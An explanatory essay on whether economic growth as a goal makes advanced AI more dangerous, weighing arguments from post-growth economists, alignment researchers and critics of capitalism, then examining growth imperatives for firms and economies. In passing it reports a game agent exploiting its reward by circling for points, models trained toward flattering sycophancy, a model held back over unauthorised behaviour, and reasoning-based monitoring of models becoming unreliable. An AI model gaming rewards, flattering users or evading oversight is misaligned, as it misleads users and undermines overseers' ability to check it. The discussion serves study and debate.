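# Economic growth and the risks of advanced AI

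## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some economists and critics of the technology industry argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is more dangerous when people develop it in an economy organised around growth. They expect that in an economy with other aims, such as providing enough for everyone within environmental limits, the same technology would do less social and environmental harm and be less likely to cause a catastrophe. The ecologist Pueyo (2018) made an early version of this argument in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gave the problem its name.

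Suppose a company has finished training a new model. It can release the model now or spend three more months testing it for dangerous behaviour. Waiting would delay sales, and some customers may switch to a rival and stay there. The tests might find nothing, but if the model has a serious fault, much of the damage will fall on people who never dealt with the company. Supporters of the claim think a growth-based economy pushes the company towards releasing now, and that many such decisions over the years make AI more dangerous.

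Real companies face versions of this choice. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of its head of safety systems. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later, the head of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies in the present economy do sometimes wait, so the claim has to be about how often and for how long.

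### Growth and the people who reject it as a goal

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but don't count the flour in it again. In the IMF's *Measuring GDP*, a baker's loaf adds to GDP if a customer buys it but not if the baker's family eats it, although the ingredients count either way. Economic growth is a rise in real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation.

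GDP does not measure how well people live. It omits unpaid work and does not show who gets the income. Van den Bergh (2018) points out in *Agrowth instead of anti- and pro-growth* that GDP leaves out the damage from polluted air or water but counts the money people spend on cleaning up the pollution.

Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal over time. If output starts at Y and grows continuously at a rate g, then after t years it is Y × e^(gt). Setting this equal to 2Y gives the doubling time:

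T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

At 3% a year, roughly the pace of the world economy in recent decades, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in 2.3 years. (If growth compounds once a year, ln(1 + g) replaces g in the formula, and the doubling times become 23.4 and 2.6 years.) In 25 years, an economy growing at 3% roughly doubles, while one growing at 30% becomes about 700 times as large. The 30% rate comes from the debate about AI. O'Neill and colleagues chart one scenario in which output per person grows by 30% a year, compared with a long-run trend of about 2%.

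AI could make the world much richer without causing explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, distinguishes the size of the increase in output from its pace. If AI can add at most nine times the existing input to each task it takes over, even full automation raises world output at most about tenfold. A tenfold rise means growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, but 4.7% a year if it takes fifty, a rate that several countries have sustained for decades.

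A growth-based economy is one whose policies and institutions aim at rising output or depend on it. An economy can do one without the other. For example, a government might publish no growth target but still have pensions, debts and tax plans that are sustainable only if output rises. A separate, disputed idea, called the growth imperative, is that companies and whole economies must grow to avoid failure.

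The term "post-growth" covers several schools of thought that reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025) describes societies that meet everyone's needs without growth and stay within their fair share of the planetary boundaries, which are scientists' estimates of how much disruption of the climate, water, living species and so on the Earth can safely take. Steady-state economics, one of these schools, aims to keep resource use low and stable. Doughnut economics, another, seeks an economy that stays between a floor of basic needs and a ceiling of environmental limits.

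Degrowth goes the furthest of the post-growth schools. It is a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries, so a recession does not count. Kallis and colleagues describe a smaller GDP as a probable outcome of using far fewer resources, not as the goal, and think economies should become able to withstand it. Degrowth is also the most openly anti-capitalist of these schools; the others leave open whether some reformed capitalism would be enough.

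Agrowth means ignoring GDP and judging each government policy by its effect on welfare and the environment, whether output rises or falls. The environmental economist van den Bergh (2011) proposed it in *Environment versus growth* as an alternative to degrowth, a word that by then had at least five meanings: falling GDP, less consumption, shorter working hours, a physically smaller economy, and an exit from capitalism. The paper's climate figures show why one might favour agrowth. If income per person grows by 1.5% a year, emissions per unit of GDP must fall by about 4.4% a year to keep warming within 2°C. With no growth they must still fall by 2.9% a year, so ending growth would remove about a third of the required annual cut.

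The difference between degrowth and agrowth matters for AI too. Agrowth, or indifference to growth, should be enough if the problem is that pursuing growth makes companies and governments hurry, and nobody would have to want output to fall. It may well not be enough if the problem is how much electricity and material a larger economy uses. People who argue for the claim often switch between these two problems.

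### Growth, profit, competition and private ownership

Critics of the AI industry tend to name several culprits at once. O'Neill and colleagues, for instance, put competition, profit and speed in a single list of misaligned incentives. In practice the culprits do come together, since a large AI company is usually privately owned, seeks profit, fights rivals and wants to expand. But each can exist without the others:

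- **The aim of growth.** The Soviet five-year plans set rising output targets for state-owned factories. The factories did not compete for customers, and their managers answered for tonnage far more than for profit.
- **The profit motive.** Many governments have run tobacco or salt monopolies to raise revenue. Such a monopoly seeks profit with no rival and no private owner, and it can go on for decades without selling any more than it did at the start.
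- **Competition.** In the early 1950s James Watson and Francis Crick in Cambridge raced Linus Pauling in California to find the structure of DNA, with no product to sell and no shareholders to please.
- **Private ownership.** A family may own a wood and simply leave it alone.

Mixed cases, in which a firm makes a profit without growing or grows without making a profit, are more common. A restaurant can make a good profit every year, pay it all to its owner and never open a second branch. A start-up can sell below cost for years to gain users. Pueyo relies on this difference between profit and growth, taking from several schools of economics the view that firms tend to maximise their growth rate, which is related to maximising profit but not the same.

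People who agree that something is wrong with the incentives may therefore disagree about what it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial pressure can drive a "race to the bottom" and so increase the dangers of AI, which grants a good part of the critics' case. Yet the essay also lists much faster economic growth among the benefits of AI. Karpf (2026), replying in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, endorses the warning and blames a race for market share and investors' cash, but doubts that the industry should police itself. This complaint is about rivalry and weak regulation, and someone could share it without objecting to growth.

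OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. If that is right, a remedy that ends the race between companies could reduce one danger but make a concentration of power more likely.

### Alignment and externalities

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, but this definition doesn't specify which people. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep subscribers from leaving, and the system makes the cancellation page impossible to find. If the managers wanted this, the system is aligned with them, but its customers would not call it aligned. Much technical research on alignment addresses systems that fail to do what their developers want. The economic alignment problem is the claim that AI cannot be expected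 to serve human wellbeing while the economy that builds it serves other ends. This problem would remain even if engineers could make a system follow any instruction perfectly.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is left out of its price. Factory smoke is the usual example of a cost. Published safety research is an example of a benefit, since rival companies can use it for free.

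The choice between release and testing shows how an externality works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model would earn $100 million a month in profit, so three months of testing would cost the company $300 million. Testing lowers the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $5 billion through lawsuits and lost business.

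For the company, testing saves 1% of $5 billion in expected losses, or $50 million. That is much less than $300 million, so the company releases the model. For society as a whole, testing saves 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it is worth doing even if users also lose $300 million by waiting for the model. The company can reach its decision without miscalculating or meaning harm, because most of the damage would fall on others.

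This calculation doesn't depend on growth. A company in a stagnant economy would make the same decision if it faced the same figures, and a law that made it pay for all the damage would reverse the decision in either economy. This makes it hard to blame growth in particular. But growth would matter if investors had bought the company's shares expecting rapid expansion, and a quarter without a new model would cut its value by $2 billion. Managers who care about the share price would then have a reason to release the model even under full liability, because the $1 billion saved by waiting is less than the $2 billion lost. Competition can have a similar effect if customers who leave during the three-month delay never come back.

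### Social, environmental and existential harm

Social harm here means damage to how people live and govern themselves: lost jobs and wages, wider inequality, manipulation, and the concentration of power in a few companies or states. Environmental harm includes the electricity, water and minerals that data centres and their hardware use, and the waste they leave. It also includes indirect harm from any extra production and consumption that AI makes possible, and this indirect harm could be much larger.

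Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Permanently losing control of humanity's future to AI systems would be one, even if people went on living comfortably. A social harm can therefore become existential if it is severe enough and nobody can reverse it.

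Evidence about one kind of harm is often of little use in assessing another. For example, measurements of a data centre's water use do not help predict whether its owner will lose control of a model. The remedies also differ. Governments can tax emissions, and courts can award damages after an accident, but nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a company take the full harm of extinction into account.

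### The four steps

The claim is a chain, and each step can fail on its own.

1. **The economy is driven to grow.** This could be because governments and investors want growth, or because companies and public finances get into trouble without it. Either will do here, although the second would be much harder to change.
2. **That drive shapes how people build and use AI.** It is not enough that AI companies exist in a growing economy. The drive to grow has to alter their decisions, over and above the effects of scientific ambition, say, or military rivalry.
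3. **AI built that way is more dangerous.** Haste may mean less testing. On the other hand, companies that want to keep their customers have some reason to make their systems reliable, and a growing economy has more money to spend on safety.
4. **A different economy would make it less dangerous.** The comparison has to be with the same technology built under other aims. If a post-growth economy were safer only because it never built advanced AI, that would be an argument for not building it, which a growth-based economy could also follow. And if only some countries changed course, the others might carry on as before.

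Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance. The answer may also differ between harms. A person could consistently accept all four steps for electricity and water but stop at the third for human extinction.

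## The argument that AI alignment is partly an economic problem

The two main versions of this argument start from opposite assumptions about the technology. Pueyo supposes that engineers have solved the technical side of alignment and asks what could still go wrong. O'Neill and colleagues write that alignment currently has no solution and that the economy is part of the problem. A breakthrough in alignment would remove part of O'Neill and colleagues' argument but would not affect Pueyo's.

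### Pueyo's thought experiment

Pueyo imagines superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything, arriving in an economy where governments see their main job as creating and protecting markets. In this scenario, governments no longer interfere with the market and very advanced AI has removed most technical obstacles, so two limits on companies have almost disappeared.

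Nobody in this story gives a machine a bad goal. Companies that keep more of their income can expand faster, so they come to make up more and more of the economy, whatever their managers wanted. Some economists compare this process to natural selection. Selection here favours retained earnings, which Pueyo writes, for all companies together, as

RE = F_E(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

- RE is retained earnings, the money that companies keep in a given period.
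- F is total production. It depends on natural resources (R), labour (L) and capital (K), which includes intelligent machines. The subscript E is the state of the environment, which also affects how much companies can produce.
- w is wages, so w·L is the total wage bill.
- i is the dividends and interest that companies pay to households, per unit of capital.
- δ is depreciation, the rate at which capital wears out or goes out of date.
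- g is net taxes. (It has nothing to do with the growth rate.)

Suppose companies produce 100, pay 55 in wages, 15 in dividends and interest and 10 in taxes, and lose 15 to depreciation. They keep 5. If they could cut wages by 10 without losing any output, they would keep 15 and have three times as much to spend on expansion. Wages, dividends and taxes all reduce what companies keep, but they are also the main ways people get a share of what companies produce.

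Companies can cut their wage bills by replacing people with machines, and Pueyo finds it plausible that labour falls towards zero. But people could stay cheaper for some work, because machines need scarce minerals, while human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles. Even then, they would earn only enough to survive and keep working. Pueyo also expects companies to use AI to shape what people want, and cites evidence that advertising already leads to longer hours and lower wages.

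Competition should also eliminate dividends to households, because companies that pay them have less to reinvest than companies that have no real owners or belong to other companies. Governments that exist to serve markets would have to negotiate taxes with these companies.

Pueyo thinks that the rich and powerful would not escape. Senior managers do mental work, which AI would do better. Owners are useful as long as they decide where capital goes, but automated systems already determined half to two-thirds of US share trading when he was writing. He calls an owner who draws an income but decides nothing "parasitic". Parasites in nature survive heavy losses by breeding fast, which shareholders cannot do. In the end, companies would mostly sell equipment to one another, and production would serve no human purpose.

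The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would make people rich. Pueyo answers that a tiny share buys very little if food and other essentials stay scarce and companies bid up their price. Pueyo's argument depends on this scarcity, because selection alone shrinks people's share without necessarily leaving them deprived. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size and both earn 10% a year on their capital. One group keeps everything, while the other pays half its earnings to its owners and so grows by 5% a year. After fifty years, the companies that pay dividends have fallen from half of the total to about 9%, but both they and their dividends have grown to more than eleven times their original size. Their owners are much better off unless they need something whose supply cannot grow with everything else. If the price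 of farmland rises in line with the total size of all these companies, it goes up about 64-fold, and the dividends buy less than a fifth as much land as before.

There are other reasons for doubt. Charities and mutual insurers have no shareholders to pay, and many charities pay little tax, yet they have not driven ordinary companies out of business. The equation also assumes that companies grow mainly out of their own earnings, but the leading AI developers have grown on money from investors who expect a return. Finally, a market economy needs courts that enforce property rights, and those courts would let shareholders replace a board that refused to pay them.

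Selection also works best on large populations over long periods, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. With so few, individual managers' decisions matter a great deal. *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter with a similar view of markets, claims that no chief executive is really free to want anything but more profit. This is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted costly delays.

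Governments could intervene, but Pueyo expects them to struggle, because power that has passed to markets is hard to take back and because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in 2015, nobody knew how to write rules for AI software. The European Union has since adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act, so writing rules is possible. It is less clear whether governments can enforce them against companies they depend on.

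Pueyo has no data on whether companies that retain more crowd out the rest, and he describes the uncertainty as vast. But if his scenario is even possible, solving technical alignment would not make AI safe in every economy. The scenario has less to do with growth as a national aim, because the pressure comes from companies competing to expand, which would continue even if a government dropped its GDP target.

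### How AI could inherit the aims of an economy

O'Neill and colleagues need neither superintelligence nor unregulated markets for their basic argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The present economy does not serve human wellbeing or environmental sustainability.
2. AI that people build within an economy is unlikely to serve goals that the economy itself does not serve.
3. So AI built in the present economy is unlikely to serve wellbeing or sustainability.
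4. An economy that aimed at enough for everyone within planetary boundaries would build much less dangerous AI.

The evidence for the opening premise is that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. Someone who thinks the economy has done more good than harm could still accept that this is a serious failure.

The argument's weak step is judging products by the economy that makes them. The economies that sold leaded petrol and cigarettes for decades also produced vaccines, smoke alarms and bicycles. A product's effects on people depend on the incentives, laws and professional habits around it, so a verdict on the whole economy is a poor guide to any one product. The argument works better with a narrower premise: developers build what is profitable, what is profitable in AI often differs from what is good for people,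 and nothing else corrects the difference. The conclusion then follows only where that difference exists, and it no longer depends on growth.

The comparison with a post-growth economy has a different problem. O'Neill and colleagues expect lower risks there partly because social and environmental benefit would drive development, the race between companies would ease, and strong policies would limit inequality. Such an economy would probably build safer AI. But these features are part of how it is described, so the hard question is whether giving up growth would bring them about.

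They also argue that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, could go badly wrong in an economy that aims at endless growth. Their reason is that this would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". They do not explain how training would give the AI this goal, and the sentence can be read in at least three ways.

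Developers first train today's language models to predict text, then adjust them so that their answers score well with human raters, automatic checks or other models. Neither national output nor, normally, a company's revenue is part of this process, so the argument does not describe today's models if it is read literally to mean that growth is the training objective. In experiments, researchers have instructed models to make a profit, but such an instruction differs from the objective of ordinary training.

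The sentence could instead be about market selection among AI products. Developers try many versions of a model, release the ones customers like and spend more on whatever sells. This mechanism is well known, and its effects are visible. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, point to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In their view, developers choose to train models that please people with flattery and an appearance of competence. Developers don't need to want flattery for its own sake if flattered users come back. Market selection explains why AI products have traits that sell, such as flattery, but not why an AI system would adopt exponential growth as its own goal.

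A model might instead learn to value growth from text. Newspapers, textbooks and company reports mostly treat growth as good, and models pick up attitudes from their training data. But that data also includes critics of growth, and developers then train models further to behave in particular ways. It is unclear why approval of growth in the text would become a goal the system acts on. Even if it did, changing the economy would help only slowly, because a developer in a post-growth country would still train on largely the same internet.

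So only market selection has a known mechanism, and it supports a weaker conclusion than the one O'Neill and colleagues draw. They also say that a superintelligent AI trained on the idea of endless growth might treat people as resources for its own expansion. That danger comes from pursuing any single aim without limit. They mention Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. It would be just as deadly if a state-owned factory in a stationary economy had built it, and an AI that would do anything to keep GDP constant could also be dangerous.

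In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, O'Neill and colleagues wrote that AGI "may require a new economics". They put this more firmly in the revised version, writing that AGI requires new theories and models. They also estimate how fast various measures of AI are doubling, draw five scenarios for world output per person, and compare job satisfaction with exposure to automation across 417 occupations. None of these analyses tests whether aiming for growth makes AI more dangerous. To test that, they would need to compare developers who have different aims but are otherwise similar.

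### Aligned with whom?

People can accept much of this worry without objecting to growth. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two consists of the effects on others, which economists call externalities.

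The main example is Mark, who builds a system to recommend posts on a social network and keep people using it. The system also makes politics more polarised. Mark finds out and carries on, so this is a failure of social alignment. In another version, Mark is dismayed, and the same system counts as a failure of direct alignment because he gave it too narrow a goal. Someone studying the software could not tell the two cases apart without knowing what Mark wanted, and a company has good reason to describe a harm it tolerated as an accident.

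Some invented figures show how a system can serve its owner perfectly and harm everyone else. Suppose the system can choose between three kinds of feed, with these results each year:

| Feed | Owner's profit | Net cost to other people | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' posts in date order | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million |
| The most popular posts | $70 million | $20 million | $50 million |
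| Posts that start arguments | $90 million | $100 million | −$10 million |

The owner wants the highest profit. At first the system underestimates how long people will stay to argue, so it chooses the most popular posts. Engineers then fix this fault, and the system finds the most profitable feed. Profit rises by $20 million, but other people are $80 million worse off. The improvement in direct alignment has caused society a net loss of $60 million.

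A tax equal to the cost to other people would leave the owner with the figures in the last column. The owner, still selfish and using the same obedient system, would then go back to the most popular posts. These still do $20 million of damage, which Korinek and Balwit would accept because they want operators to take externalities properly into account but do not think society should always reduce them to zero. A growing market economy can use taxes, safety mandates and professional norms as remedies.

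The third column is difficult because somebody has to decide that the political arguments cost $100 million, and people who enjoy them may disagree. Korinek and Balwit concede that there is no general way to combine everyone's preferences into one consistent ranking, so they settle for the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. Avoiding human extinction is one of these, which makes social alignment easier to define for the worst risk than for a news feed.

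This distinction clears up an ambiguity in O'Neill and colleagues' argument. An economy that rewards companies for harming others should produce failures of social alignment wherever laws and norms do not prevent them, but this does not imply that AI systems will disobey their operators. In Pueyo's scenario, AI systems are perfectly aligned with companies but not at all with people. His real disagreement with Korinek and Balwit is about governments. A tax on externalities works only if a government is strong enough to impose it, and Korinek and Balwit themselves warn that national rules may not be enough when countries compete, especially over weapons.

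### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a version of the alignment problem for decades, namely how to get an employee or contractor to do what the employer really wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an employment contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. An ideal contract would set the pay for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the facts. Designers of reward functions face similar problems. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle round the targets collecting points without finishing the race.

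Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrow a result about jobs with several parts. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to invent faults. It can therefore be better to reward the measurable part only weakly, or not at all. The same reasoning suggests that growth and profit are dangerous targets for AI development, because they are easy to measure and the absence of a hidden danger is not. Strong rewards for revenue should draw an AI company's effort away from safety, and a ministry that rewards its laboratories for the number of systems they deliver should have the same effect.

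One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's suggestions comes close to the literal reading of "training the AI to pursue exponential growth". Economists sometimes recommend selling a business to the person who runs it, so that this person cares about all its results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a system that labels photographs for a social network should similarly get rewards for the size of the network, its advertising revenue and its success in keeping staff, and perhaps penalties for bad publicity. Google's software had labelled black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on most of these measures. They put forward rewards based on a company's overall success as a way to make AI behave better. Such rewards could well help with harms that also hurt the company, but not with harms that leave it unaffected, like most of the damage in the table above.

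Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focus on what a contract leaves out. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she could lose money, her job or her reputation, and she would feel bad. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. They conclude that alignment will need systems that can find out what a community treats as wrong and take it into account.

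This is probably the best support for the idea that AI could inherit something from its economy, although they do not make that argument. A system that learns what people punish will also learn what they tolerate. In a warehouse where nobody minds broken vases as long as the boxes arrive on time, it would learn to break vases. But it would be learning local norms about damage, which can differ greatly between economies with the same growth rate.

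Economic theory also defines precisely when a market serves people. Under the first welfare theorem, if markets are perfectly competitive and cover everything, including effects on third parties, trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this a form of alignment and add that it gives little weight to anyone who starts with little. O'Neill and colleagues similarly complain that markets respond to people's ability to pay. Ordinary economics therefore already gives two reasons why a market economy may fail people: missing markets and unequal wealth.

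### Blaming capitalism

*The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (November 2026), an essay by the media scholar Nick Couldry in the socialist magazine Jacobin, makes the anti-capitalist version of the argument. Couldry begins with two people who resigned in September, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, because they thought their companies were not taking the risk to human survival seriously. He then turns to a blog post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to check what it was doing, but Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable. Pachocki also proposed pacing work on AI that takes over its own improvement, rather than halting it, because he considered such work "the only way to remain at the AI frontier".

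Couldry treats this reasoning as a symptom of capitalism. He argues that developing extremely powerful computation almost entirely for economic ends (corporate profit, national economic competition and "abstract efficiency") inevitably conflicts deeply with the goals of human life, including survival.

The facts Couldry starts from support part of his thesis. If a company can no longer check its models properly and continues because of its rivals, competition is plausibly affecting its decisions about safety. But the failure of the check is a technical problem, and a public laboratory that trained its models the same way would face it too. Couldry also counts competition between nations as part of the problem, so his thesis covers state-owned laboratories that race one another, which makes it hard to say what private ownership adds. "Inevitable" is also stronger than the evidence supports.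 Couldry acknowledges that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later, but doubts that companies would make the same choice under greater pressure. That prediction may be right, but the essay doesn't test it.

Growth hardly figures in Couldry's diagnosis, but it is central to Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, which makes a steady-state version of the argument and describes AI risk as the "apex of growth mania". Rollo argues that companies race towards AGI because they expect enormous returns from replacing human labour, even though narrower systems are safer and already useful. Rollo names a geopolitical arms race as another main reason, but does not try to estimate how much each contributes.

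Sanders and Schneier prefer to separate problems with the technology from problems with capitalism. In their example, an AI assistant for doctors could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on market incentives.

They also compare countries, which is closer to a test than anything in the two main papers. Chinese developers, in a different political and economic system, give away smaller and cheaper models. But China sets itself growth targets, and American limits on chip exports give its companies a separate reason to economise, so we can learn little about growth from the contrast. Switzerland is a more interesting case because its public institutions built a model called Apertus inside an ordinary market economy, using licensed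 data, existing public computers and hydropower. Changing the owner and purpose was apparently enough to change how people built the system. However, Apertus is modest by the standards of the leading companies, and its developers were not racing to build the world's most capable AI.

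## Whether companies and economies are forced to grow

The Swiss institutions behind Apertus could settle for a modest model without going out of business. Many critics of growth think ordinary companies and whole market economies lack this freedom. If so, persuading managers and ministers to care less about growth would achieve little, because the managers who agreed would soon see their companies go bankrupt and the ministers would soon lose office.

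Whether companies and economies are forced to grow depends partly on how "forced" is defined. In *Defining growth dependence*, Janischewski, Bohnenberger and colleagues (2026) distinguish growth drivers, growth imperatives and growth dependence. A growth driver encourages growth but does not penalise its absence. A growth imperative threatens extremely harmful consequences, such as bankruptcy, if growth stops. A system is growth-dependent if it needs growth to keep doing something that matters to people, even if it would survive without growth. For example, a labour market still exists when unemployment rises, but it stops giving many people a living. Janischewski and colleagues also advise against calling a system growth-dependent just because the change from growth to no growth would be painful, since a stock market, for example, might crash once and then work normally at lower prices.

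### Pressure on companies

A company, such as a restaurant that never opens a second branch, can need profit without needing to grow. *Fear of stagnation?* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2017) recounts a debate on this point. The Marxian economist Richard Smith held that companies must "grow or die", partly because shareholders keep pressing for more profit. The ecological economist Philip Lawn replied that the rule is actually "profit or die", and that companies can also raise profits by improving quality or cutting costs.

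Richters and Siemoneit agree with Lawn except when a rival brings in better technology. In a hypothetical example, a workshop sells 1,000 chairs a year at $100 each, and each chair costs $90 to make. A rival installs a machine that costs $30,000 a year and cuts other costs to $50 a chair, then lowers its price to $75. If the workshop matches this price without the machine, it loses $15 on every chair. If it installs the machine too, it earns $25 a chair towards the $30,000, so it must grow by a fifth, to 1,200 chairs a year, to break even.

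AI developers are in a similar position, because training a model is expensive while serving one more customer costs comparatively little. They need many customers to recover the training cost, and a rival with a better model can take those customers away.

Even if every company is under pressure to grow, the whole economy may not have to. If demand for chairs stays the same, some workshops will expand and others will close. A few may survive at their old size by selling something different, such as handmade chairs, although Richters and Siemoneit think few firms manage this outside niches.

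Bad luck might also force companies to grow. In a simulation by the economists Myron Gordon and Jeffrey Rosenthal, profits vary at random and every company that does not grow eventually goes bankrupt, while growing companies can build up a reserve. Richters and Siemoneit reject this result because the simulated owners always invest and withdraw money at fixed rates, whereas real owners can take out less in a bad year.

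A company can pay interest on its debt without growing. If it owes $100 million at 5%, it must pay $5 million a year in interest, which it can do from steady sales. The pressure to grow comes from borrowing against sales that the company does not have yet.

Investors' expectations work differently. A standard textbook formula values a company whose dividends grow at a constant rate as

P = D / (r − g)

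where P is the value of the company, D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the growth rate of dividends. Suppose D is $5 billion and r is 8%. If investors expect growth of 5% a year, the company is worth about $167 billion. If they expect none, it is worth $62.5 billion. More than 60% of its value disappears although next year's dividend is the same. (In practice, a company that stopped expanding could pay a larger dividend, which would soften the fall.)

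A fall like this hurts managers and staff who own shares, and it makes raising money harder. It does not bankrupt a company that can pay its bills, so investors' expectations push most companies to grow but do not force them to. However, a company that loses money and relies on new investment may well fail if investors stop believing in its growth.

### Pressure on whole economies

For a whole economy, the best-supported reason for needing growth is employment. If output per hour of work rises by 1.5% a year while total output and working hours per person stay constant, the economy needs about 14% fewer workers after ten years. If AI raised productivity growth to 4% a year, the economy would need about 32% fewer. Janischewski and colleagues report that most studies find that unemployment rises when growth is low, a pattern economists call Okun's law, and that it tends to rise at zero growth.

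People could share the work instead. In the 1.5% case, everyone could keep a job if the working week fell from 40 hours to about 34.5 over the decade. Kallis and colleagues describe models of Canada and France in which shorter hours and a shift towards labour-intensive work keep people employed without growth. No country has yet adopted such a programme in full, and Richters and Siemoneit doubt that redistributing work would be enough. They also describe a loop in which governments promote new technology to create growth and jobs, but the technology lets other employers manage with fewer workers, so governments then need more growth. Government support for AI could easily have this effect.

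Public finances can also depend on growth. If a government's revenue covers all its spending except interest, its debt as a share of GDP changes each year by roughly

(r − g) × d

where d is the present ratio of debt to GDP, r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate of GDP, both including inflation. Take a debt of 100% of GDP and interest at 3%. With growth of 4%, the ratio falls by about one percentage point a year. With no growth it rises by three points in the first year and reaches about 181% after twenty years. The government could prevent this by running a surplus of 3% of GDP before interest, but that means higher taxes or lower spending. Jackson and Jackson (2025), in *Public debt and the post-growth challenge*, describe this as an uncomfortable choice between fiscal contraction and a spiralling debt ratio.

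This applies less widely than it seems to, because inflation raises g and a central bank can influence r. Janischewski and colleagues know of no systematic analysis showing that public finance as a whole depends on growth. Whether a government needs growth varies with the rules and the promises it has made. For example, a pension fund that relies on investment returns is more likely to need growth than a scheme that pays pensioners out of today's wages.

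Politicians have a further reason to want growth, because without it one group's income can rise only at the expense of another's. Kallis and colleagues report research that treats growth as a political imperative, which governments adopted partly to defuse conflicts over income and partly because of the Cold War. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called growing production a "battering ram" against capitalism in 1958, so political pressure to grow can affect a state-owned economy too.

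### Whether interest makes growth necessary

Interest on loans does not necessarily force an economy to grow. Some critics argue that it does, because commercial banks create most money by making loans, and borrowers have to pay back more than they received. They conclude that total debt must keep growing and that the economy must grow with it. But if the people who receive the interest spend it, borrowers can earn it back and use it for their next payment.

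Binswanger (2009), in *Is there a growth imperative in capitalist economies?*, makes a more careful case. In a simplified version, companies borrow $100 and pay it out as wages, and workers spend it all on the companies' products. The companies now have their $100 back but also owe $5 in interest. If the bank pays this $5 to its staff and shareholders and they spend it, the companies can earn that too. But if the bank keeps $1 to strengthen its own finances, only $4 comes back, and companies as a group are $1 short. Unless somebody borrows and spends more, some companies make losses and close, which reduces spending and causes further losses. In Binswanger's model, the economy therefore shrinks unless growth stays above a positive threshold, which he put at about 0.45% a year. He lowered this minimum to zero in a book ten years later.

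In *Credit creation and the ‘growth imperative’*, Jackson and Victor (2015) reach the opposite conclusion with a larger model. It tracks every payment between households, companies, banks and the government, so that one party's spending is always another's income. They start with an economy of $2 trillion, roughly the size of Canada's or Britain's, and charge 5% interest on loans. Output stays constant year after year, both at that rate and at the others they try, from zero to 15%.

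The disagreement results from different assumptions about what banks do with their profits. Binswanger assumes that banks must go on keeping part of them. In Jackson and Victor's model, banks keep only what they need to finance changes in their loans and other holdings, and pay the rest to households. A safety rule still requires them to hold safe assets worth 8% of their loans, but a bank whose loans stay at $1,000 needs the same $80 of safe assets every year, so it has no reason to add to them.

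Jackson and Victor make the stronger argument. Richters and Siemoneit likewise object that models like Binswanger's require banks to build up capital even when their lending does not grow, without any theoretical justification. Binswanger (2015) replied to two other critics that their papers also confirm a growth imperative, and he took this as a sign that the finding is robust. But agreement among these models does not explain why a bank with constant lending would need ever more capital.

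Jackson and Victor do not prove that capitalism would be comfortable without growth. They choose starting values that keep everything in their model constant. Households spend 83% of their disposable income plus about $200 billion from their wealth, which adds up to exactly what they earn. If people insisted on saving more every year, the economy would not stay in this state. *The Structure Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* argues that saving habits keep interest rates above the level needed for full employment, which creates a political need for growth. On that view, the problem is again jobs rather than interest as such.

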